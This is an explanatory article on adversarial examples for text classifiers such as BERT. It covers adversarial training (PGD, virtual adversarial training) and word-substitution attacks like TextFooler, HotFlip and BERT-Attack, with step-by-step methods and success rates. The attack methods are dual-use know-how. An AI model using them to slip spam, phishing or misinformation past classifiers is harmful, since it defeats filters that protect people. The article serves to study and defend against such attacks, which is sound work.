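# Adversarial examples in neural text classifiers, and how adversarial training methods such as FreeLB and SMART affect generalisation

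## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and adversarial training: the background

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Since about 2018, most have been neural networks trained first on a large body of unlabelled text and then on the task itself. They score well on ordinary test sets, but an opponent can often change a classifier's answer by replacing a few words with near-synonyms that would not change a human reader's answer. Adversarial training, the standard attempt to fix this, trains the network on inputs deliberately altered to make it err. For text, these methods usually alter the vectors of numbers that represent the words rather than the words themselves. FreeLB and SMART, two such methods from 2019, became known chiefly for raising accuracy on unaltered text, which experience with images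 had given little reason to expect.

### From text to class probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so it needs a numerical form of the text. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the early work on this subject used BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a network with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens that uses the words on both sides of a token to compute its output vector. Each token in the vocabulary has a word embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. The network adds one vector to this embedding for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to. The encoder, a stack of 12 or 24 layers that mix information between positions, then turns these sums into one output vector per token.

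Classification uses only one of these output vectors, C, which belongs to the special marker at the start of every BERT input and serves as a summary of the whole text. Multiplying C by a small matrix of class weights W gives one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: p = softmax(CWᵀ).

The loss measures how far the prediction is from the truth. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.69 gives a loss of 0.371. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number in the calculation, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and moves them a little in the opposite direction. Adversarial methods depend on using the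 same procedure to compute the gradient with respect to the input while holding the parameters fixed.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then trains the network on labelled examples of one task, changing all the parameters, though only W is new. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour of fine-tuning on a single Google processor for any of their results. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) pre-trained a network of BERT's design for longer and on ten times as much text, and dropped an exercise in which the network guessed whether one passage followed another. FreeLB and SMART both act during fine-tuning.

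Their first test was GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Five of the tasks come up repeatedly in the literature on adversarial training.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Training examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | Accuracy |
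| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical English | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | Accuracy |

Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of detected paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases detected. The overall GLUE score is an unweighted average over tasks, so a point gained on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, counts as much as a point gained on MNLI. This matters when a method's gains come mostly from tasks with little training data.

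### Adversarial examples, in images and in text

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which applied it to images with changes too slight to see that nonetheless switched a network's prediction. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, give the usual formal version. An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ for which

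‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f is the classifier's prediction, δ the perturbation and ε the perturbation radius, the largest size allowed. The formula leaves out a condition that everybody intends: the correct label must stay the same. With images a small ε takes care of it. With text it does not, and most of the difficulty of the subject starts here.

One obstacle is that words are discrete. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but there is no word between "film" and "films". In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) explain that words are represented as one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single one marking the word, and that no infinitesimal step leads from one such vector to another. An attacker must instead search among whole-word substitutions. Altinisik and colleagues note that m words with n candidate substitutes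 each give (n+1)ᵐ possible texts, which is about 60 million for ten words with five candidates each. Practical attacks such as TextFooler, a word-substitution program, search only part of this space.

The other obstacle is preserving meaning. Readers can see every change to a text, as *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) observes, and changing a single word can alter what the text means. If an edit changes the correct output along with the prediction, the attack fails, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out, because the classifier's new prediction is correct for the edited text.

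Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, replaced the idea of an invisible change with a list of constraints that an attacker may have to meet. They illustrated these with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar, "5umm3r's" strays too far from the original spelling, and "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical but would make readers suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the task. For a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In a clear example from the same paper, changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's prediction for a one-line review that advises the reader to skip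 the film and buy the soundtrack.

Attacks often fail to meet this standard. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on text encoders for image-and-text models, cites a study in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the meaning of the sentence, and uses single-character attacks instead for that reason. Any measure of a classifier's weakness to word substitution may therefore count some correct predictions as errors.

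Perturbing the embeddings avoids the problem that text is discrete, because embeddings are vectors and can be changed by any amount. However, the perturbed vector generally doesn't correspond to any word, so the method never produces a text that anyone could send to a classifier. Words with nearby embeddings can also differ in meaning. In a sentiment classifier that Miyato and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, the third-nearest neighbour of "good" was "bad". Training on perturbed embeddings is embedding-space training, whereas word-level training uses real texts with some of their words replaced. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *FreeLB* that an adversary who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only edit text, because it can make changes that no edit could. This follows only if the perturbation radius is large enough to include the substitutes a real attacker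 would use, and a small ball around the vector for "film" may contain no other word.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by putting a worst case inside that average. Written for embeddings X, with parameters θ and label y, the objective is

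min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(X + δ; θ), y ) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack that finds, for each training example, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss L most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The expectation E averages the loss over the examples.

A logistic classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and labels +1 and −1 is small enough to work through by hand. Its logit is z = w·x, and its loss on an example with label y is log(1 + e^(−yz)). For the input x = (0.5, 0.2) with label +1, the logit is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the probability of the correct class is 0.69 and the loss is 0.371.

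A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 raises the loss most when it points directly against w, because the logit falls fastest in that direction. Dividing w by its length, √5 ≈ 2.236, and multiplying by −0.1 gives δ ≈ (−0.089, 0.045). The perturbed input is about (0.411, 0.245), its logit is 0.8 − 0.1 × 2.236 ≈ 0.576, and the loss rises to about 0.446. A step of the same length at right angles to w would leave the logit and the loss unchanged. The prediction is still correct because the logit is positive, and flipping it would take a perturbation of length about 0.36.

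The outer half is one training step with a learning rate of 1, using the gradient with respect to the weights at the perturbed input. This step moves the weights to about (2.148, −0.912) and lowers the worst loss within the same radius from 0.446 to about 0.417.

The choice of norm matters as much as the radius. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) solved the logistic case with a separate limit on the change to each coordinate. With this limit, a radius of 0.1 lowers the logit here by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, to 0.5. The drop also grows with the number of coordinates, and they use this to explain why changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong answer when spread over thousands of pixels.

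In a logistic classifier one step finds the exact worst case. A deep network has a curved loss, and the usual search there is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use for embeddings, each ascent step is

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ ),

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, α is the step size, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The projection Π leaves its argument alone if the length is at most ε and otherwise shrinks it to length ε. In the hand example, starting from zero with α = 0.06, the first step lowers the logit to 0.666. The next would carry the perturbation to length 0.12, outside the radius, so the projection pulls it back to 0.1 and the logit ends at 0.576 as before.

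PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum in a deep network, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together. Zhu and colleagues saw almost identical values from 100 starting points around the embeddings of RoBERTa models. PGD makes training slower, because K ascent steps need K forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training needs one.

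### Three kinds of accuracy, and a puzzle

Papers on adversarial training often claim better "generalisation". Most often this means clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples from the training domain that the classifier gets right. It can also mean accuracy under attack, the share the classifier still gets right after an attack has tried to change its predictions, or out-of-domain accuracy, its score on the same task with text from a different source. GLUE includes a mild test of out-of-domain accuracy, since MNLI has a "matched" test section from the same sources as the training data and a "mismatched" section from other sources. The smaller BERT model scored 84.6% on the matched section and 83.4% on the mismatched one.

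Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret unless the attack is named. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), the accuracy of a word-level convolutional network fell from 76.83% on clean text to 44.28% under one attack, 27.58% under another and 5.82% under a third, which was also allowed to change considerably more words. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked examples on which the prediction changes. If the attacker tries only examples that the classifier originally got right, these drops correspond to success rates of about 42%, 64% and 92%.

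By 2019, the evidence from image classification was that adversarial training raises accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after normal training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found the same decline in clean accuracy on several datasets and proved that it is unavoidable for some data. The decline has since become smaller but has not disappeared. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image models with normally trained ones. Where there was a figure for a normally trained model with exactly the same architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy was between 4 and 14 points, depending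 on the dataset and the type of perturbation. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack.

On text, adversarial training seemed to improve generalisation instead. Miyato and colleagues had already cut the error on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21% by perturbing embeddings, and Zhu and colleagues raised the GLUE score of the smaller BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4. Altinisik and colleagues remark that such gains contradict the common view that robustness comes at the expense of generalisation.

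Adversarial training has also improved results on images. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to lower the error on handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Tsipras and colleagues found that it helped on images when training examples were few, and several GLUE tasks have only a few thousand. The text experiments on GLUE also started from pre-trained networks and perturbed embeddings, while the image experiments perturbed the input itself. A difference in results between the two fields therefore need not come from a difference between language and images.

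## TextFooler: changing a few words to flip BERT's prediction

TextFooler is a program that swaps words in a text for near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker knows nothing about the classifier's parameters or training data but can submit texts and see the class probabilities. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used it to reduce BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86% to 11.5%. Researchers have since tested many defences against it, including embedding-space training, and *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) still used it, on large language models that review scientific papers.

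### How the attack works

TextFooler first finds the words that matter most to the prediction. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If that probability is 0.95 for the whole sentence and 0.70 without the word "contrived", the importance score of "contrived" is 0.25. When a deletion changes the prediction, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then sorts the words by score and drops function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would break the grammar.

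TextFooler starts with the highest-ranked word and collects up to 50 neighbours from a set of word vectors made for finding synonyms. These vectors come from counter-fitting, which adjusts an existing embedding space to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Jin and colleagues give the minimum similarity as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.

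Two filters shorten the list of candidates. A candidate must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and the sentence must stay close in meaning to what it was before the swap. The program measures this similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector.

TextFooler then tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them change the prediction, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The search is greedy, so it never revisits an earlier replacement.

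One published example is a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier labelled the new version positive. The classifier was a recurrent network, an older type of model than BERT.

### What it did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The table gives their results for the smaller BERT model, fine-tuned separately on each task. SNLI and MNLI ask whether one sentence implies another, and the rest are ordinary classification tasks.

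| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (film reviews, full length) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
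| Fake News (real or fake article) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI, matched section | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

On MR this comes to about three words per sentence. Older networks without pre-training did even worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of the words changed. The fake-news detector held up best because the attack could easily make real articles look fake to it but had much more difficulty making fake ones look real.

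The attack's success depends mostly on choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues chose the same number of words at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News. Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered accuracy on IMDB only from 13.6% to 11.2%, which suggests that the filter let most substitutions through.

### Two other sources of replacements

TextFooler takes its candidates from a fixed list of neighbours and tests them by querying the classifier. HotFlip, an earlier attack by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), uses the gradient instead, so the attacker needs the network's parameters. Each character or word enters the network as a one-hot vector, and the gradient contains a derivative of the loss for every entry in that vector, including the zeros. Swapping symbol a for symbol b removes one entry and adds another, so the estimated rise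 in the loss L is

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

One backward pass scores every possible swap in the text. The scores are approximate because replacing a whole symbol is not a small step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly attacked a news classifier that reads characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about the South African township of Soweto moved its prediction from World, at 57%, to Science/Technology, at 95%. Such typos had little effect on human readers, with the median accuracy of crowd workers falling only from 87.49% to 85.71%. When swapping whole words, they required the replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and ruled out function words and other forms of the same word. With one or two swaps allowed, their attack, HotFlip, found adversarial examples for only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had got right.

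BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), uses BERT to propose replacements, since its pre-training lets it suggest words for any position in a sentence. The attack leaves the original word in the input and takes BERT's top predictions for that position as candidates. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess. Unlike neighbours from a fixed embedding, these candidates fit the surrounding sentence. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per text, fewer than half as many as TextFooler needed. However, a word can fit the sentence and still mean something different from the original. Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks, but they acknowledge that antonyms and unrelated words sometimes get through.

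### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers check 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. The altered sentences' average similarity to the originals was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

Morris and colleagues objected to asking judges how similar two texts are, because texts that share nearly every word look similar even when the one changed word reverses the meaning. They instead showed ten crowd workers both versions of each example, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree".

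Ten printed examples of attacks on film reviews, picked at random, make the score easier to understand. TextFooler succeeded on nine. It changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in one review and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" in another, so BERT's new answer is arguably right in both cases. A third, lukewarm review called its subject "a passable date film". Replacing "passable" with "presentable" moved BERT from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive, which looks like a plain mistake.

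Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers judge single substitutions. For each of four attacks on BERT, the workers saw 100 substitutions in a window of eleven words and rated from 1 to 7 whether the meaning survived. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions averaged above 5, the score for "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks were valid, counting an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was. If a substitution is valid with probability p, and q(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

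P(valid) ≈ Σ q(i) pⁱ.

With p = 0.24, an attack with two substitutions has just under a 6% chance of preserving meaning, and one with three has about a 1.4% chance. The sum came to roughly 4% for TextFooler and 1% for the worst of the four attacks. They therefore claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

This standard is demanding. The formula treats substitutions as independent, and one loose near-synonym disqualifies an attack even if no reader would change the label because of it. For example, "great" and "good" differ in meaning, but a sentiment classifier should label both positive.

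Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants to mark reviews as positive or negative and say whether they thought a computer had altered them. The participants read over 3,000 reviews of at most 50 words from three sentiment datasets, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. They gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts, with large differences between attacks. Four of the attacks also appear in the study by Hauser and colleagues, including PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and BAE, which uses BERT.

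| Attack | Substitutions that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Altered texts that readers suspected (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order. People labelled BAE's altered texts little better than chance, so many of its successes are not classifier errors. TextFooler's 85.9% does not differ significantly from the figure for the originals. Most of its substitutions alter the meaning, but on short reviews they seldom alter it enough to change the label, so most of BERT's mistakes there seem to be real. The texts are still clumsy, and readers suspected 61.5% of them, compared with 21.43% of the originals. An earlier comparison, *Elephant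 in the Room* (2020), also found that TextFooler was generally the best of three attacks when people judged the results, with HotFlip close behind.

However, word swaps are less likely to change the correct label in sentiment classification than in tasks that depend on more exact meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020) tested TextFooler on a task where the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Human accuracy on TextFooler's examples fell to 71.5%, partly because of swaps like "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". Jin and colleagues describe a similar failure when the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. If "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", it no longer follows from a premise about a kid in a red hat.

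The candidate lists explain much of this. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles, drew 30 candidates for each from the counter-fitted embedding and looked them up in WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. About 27 were none of these. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer synonyms in the right sense, averaging 0.14 with the original word left in the input and 0.08 with it hidden. WordNet's synonym lists are short, so some of the 27 may be acceptable in context, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

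The rarity of the replacement words also helps the attack. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original and replacement words occur in the AG News training data. The median was 736 occurrences for the words that TextFooler removed and 18 for the words that it inserted, so fine-tuning gave BERT few examples of the replacements.

### Success rates under stricter constraints

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning can drift further with every replaced word. When they compared each version with the original and kept the same thresholds, the attack success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences lowered the rates further, to 7.51% and 11.09%.

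Morris and colleagues raised the minimum word and sentence similarity until human judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. This gave thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, using a different sentence encoder. They also added a grammar checker because it had found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. They did not change the search procedure.

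| Dataset | Success rate, original TextFooler | Success rate, stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Swapping "film" for "films" is one of the attacks that still work under these rules. The two similarity thresholds cause almost all of the drop in success rate, and the word threshold matters most. Removing it brought the success rate back up to 52.9% on MR and 87.1% on IMDB, while removing the grammar checker never added more than two percentage points.

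To test whether the greedy search misses valid examples that a better search would find, Morris and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm on MR. The algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising. It made over 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for the greedy search, but raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. The greedy search therefore seems to miss few valid examples under these constraints.

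The constraints may be too tight. Hauser and colleagues note that their workers accepted some substitutions with similarities well below 0.9, which a strict filter removes along with the bad ones. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers edited reviews by hand while watching a sentiment classifier's response, and they produced a substantial number of adversarial examples with substitutions that kept the meaning. The workers' texts were no more natural than those of the best programs, but the workers needed far fewer attempts. BERT's weakness to fair word substitution probably lies between the figures in the table's two columns, and I'd put it nearer the lower figures for tasks that depend on exact meaning.

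Human checks are still rare in newer work. *Breaking the Reviewer* calls TextFooler's edits semantically faithful based on an automatic similarity score of 0.99, but a score that compares texts token by token will be high whenever most tokens are the same. *destroR* (2025), which studies Bangla classifiers, also relies on an automatic threshold and lists human validation as future work. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) reports that research on how people perceive adversarial text is limited.

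Human evaluations of rewritten texts have given very different results. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports on an attack that, like BERT-Attack, gets its replacements from a language model. Judges found that 7% of its texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa model, which may have required larger edits because it was harder to fool. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-written text, three annotators looked at 300 rewritten passages and found at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic, a much easier standard to meet than keeping the original meaning.

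### Whether an attack has to look natural

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. A spammer doesn't much care if a message reads oddly, as long as it gets past the filter and the offer is still readable. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated documents, who know that somebody has altered the file but don't care as long as the content is intact. A deployed filter has to deal with such text whether or not it reads naturally.

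Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that fake news, phishing and hate speech all have human targets. A phishing email in strange English makes its readers suspicious, and an insult fails if nobody recognises it as one. They accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation, and say that an attack need not satisfy human readers if the system under attack has no human readers.

There is good reason to test spam and abuse filters on unnatural text, but only if the text still serves the attacker's purpose. If the edits have turned a threat into gibberish, a filter that lets it through has made no mistake. TextFooler's reviews aroused suspicion in 61.5% of cases, but this is a weak objection to using them as a test, because suspicious text can still serve that purpose. BAE's reviews have a more serious problem, because readers could barely tell which of them were meant to be positive.

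## Miyato and colleagues, 2017: adversarial training on word embeddings

Miyato and colleagues extended adversarial training from images to text in a paper posted in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017. They wanted a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary text. They reasoned that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer, so they proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier". Regularising means changing the training so that a model fits its training examples less closely and does better on new ones. The researchers measured errors on unaltered test texts and did not attack their classifiers with altered ones.

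The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector of 1,024 numbers after each word. After the last word, a small layer turns this vector into class probabilities. Miyato and colleagues first trained the LSTM to predict the next word in labelled and unlabelled texts, an early form of pre-training. Their baseline already included this step, along with dropout, which sets random entries of the embeddings to zero during training.

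### One step along the gradient

Let s be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector, and let L(s) be the loss on that text with its correct label. Finding the worst perturbation r exactly is not feasible for a deep network, but for a small r the loss is nearly linear:

L(s + r) ≈ L(s) + g·r,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s. Only the second term depends on r. It equals ‖g‖ ‖r‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when r points along g and uses the full length allowed:

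r_adv = ε g / ‖g‖.

The same approximation gives ε times the sign of each entry of g under the per-coordinate limit that Goodfellow and colleagues used for images. r_adv is a single PGD ascent step of length ε from zero. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss at s + r_adv. It treats r_adv as a constant, even though changing the parameters would also change the worst direction.

### Why the embeddings are normalised

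If the perturbation radius ε is fixed, training can lower the adversarial loss by enlarging the embeddings, without the classifier learning anything useful. For example, if training multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the weights that read them by 100, predictions on ordinary text stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε has a hundredth of its former effect. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar when they perturbed the hidden layers of image networks, where training made the activations very large if nothing limited their size.

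To close the loophole, Miyato and colleagues replace each embedding v_k with

v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v).

E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance of each embedding coordinate over the vocabulary, with words weighted by their frequency in the training texts. Multiplying all the embeddings by 100 leaves the normalised embedding v̄_k unchanged. Normalisation alone did not lower the baseline's error on IMDB film reviews, which was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it. Zhu and colleagues later left normalisation out of FreeLB.

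Normalisation also makes it possible to judge how large a perturbation is. Each coordinate has variance 1, so a typical embedding in the IMDB model, with 256 coordinates, has a length of about 16. A radius of 5 worked well on IMDB. It applies to the whole review, which averages 239 words, so a perturbation spread evenly moves each word's embedding by about 0.32, or 2% of its length.

### Virtual adversarial training

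Computing r_adv requires the correct label. Virtual adversarial training, a method from *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), uses the model's own current prediction instead. It looks for the perturbation that changes this prediction most, and then trains the model to change it less. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q over the classes:

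KL[p‖q] = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. For example, the divergence is 0.037 if a prediction moves from 90% positive to 80%, and 0.226 if it moves from 90% to 60%.

The linear approximation fails here. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore go to the next term of the expansion:

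KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at r = 0. The r of length ε that maximises this expression points along u, the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Computing H itself is out of the question. An average IMDB review has 239 × 256 = 61,184 coordinates, so H would have about 3.7 billion entries.

Power iteration finds u without a full eigenvalue computation. It starts from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replaces d with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along u more than any other part, so d turns towards u. The product Hd does not require H either, because it is the rate at which the gradient changes along d. A finite difference estimates it from the gradients at two nearby points, ξd and 0, where ξ is a very small number. The gradient at 0 is zero, which leaves

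Hd ≈ (gradient of the KL divergence at r = ξd) / ξ.

With one iteration, the perturbation is again ε g / ‖g‖, except that g is now the gradient of the divergence at ξd.

For the logistic classifier with w = (2, −1) and an input with a 0.69 probability of the positive class, H is 0.69 × 0.31 × wwᵀ. Starting from d = (1, 0), multiplying by H once gives a vector along w. A step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the probability to 0.736, with a divergence of 0.0052. The opposite step lowers it to 0.640, with a divergence of 0.0055. The second-order formula gives both steps the same divergence, so the random start determines which one is used. Adversarial training would always use the step that makes the correct label less likely.

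With two classes, H has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so one iteration is enough unless d is perpendicular to u. More classes could need more iterations, but on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues measured an error of 14.18% with one iteration and 14.25% with four. The procedure takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

The penalty can be computed on unlabelled text because no step uses the correct label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues illustrated the benefit with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones in a plane. Early in training, the boundary between the classes ran through clusters of points, where small perturbations changed the predictions greatly. The penalty pushed the boundary out of the clusters, and the model extended the few labels to the points around them. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, later used a similar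 penalty for fine-tuning pre-trained language models.

### Results on five datasets

Miyato and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Elec, which consists of Amazon reviews of electronic products), on Reuters news with 55 topics (RCV1) and on Wikipedia pages in 14 categories (DBpedia). The last four columns give the test error rate of the one-directional LSTM.

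| Dataset | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | – |

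On IMDB, virtual adversarial training reduced the number of errors on the 25,000 test reviews by 370. Its error rate of 5.91% was slightly better than the best earlier result, 5.94%, which came from a more complicated model. The difference between 5.91% and 6.09% is 45 reviews and may be due to chance. Adversarial training without unlabelled text helped on every dataset, although the gain on RCV1 was small.

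Virtual adversarial training did worse than the baseline on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of one-sentence film reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on unlabelled text from Amazon outweighed the loss on the few, short labelled sentences, so training did more to make predictions stable than to make them correct. Each training step used 64 labelled sentences for the loss and 512 texts for the penalty.

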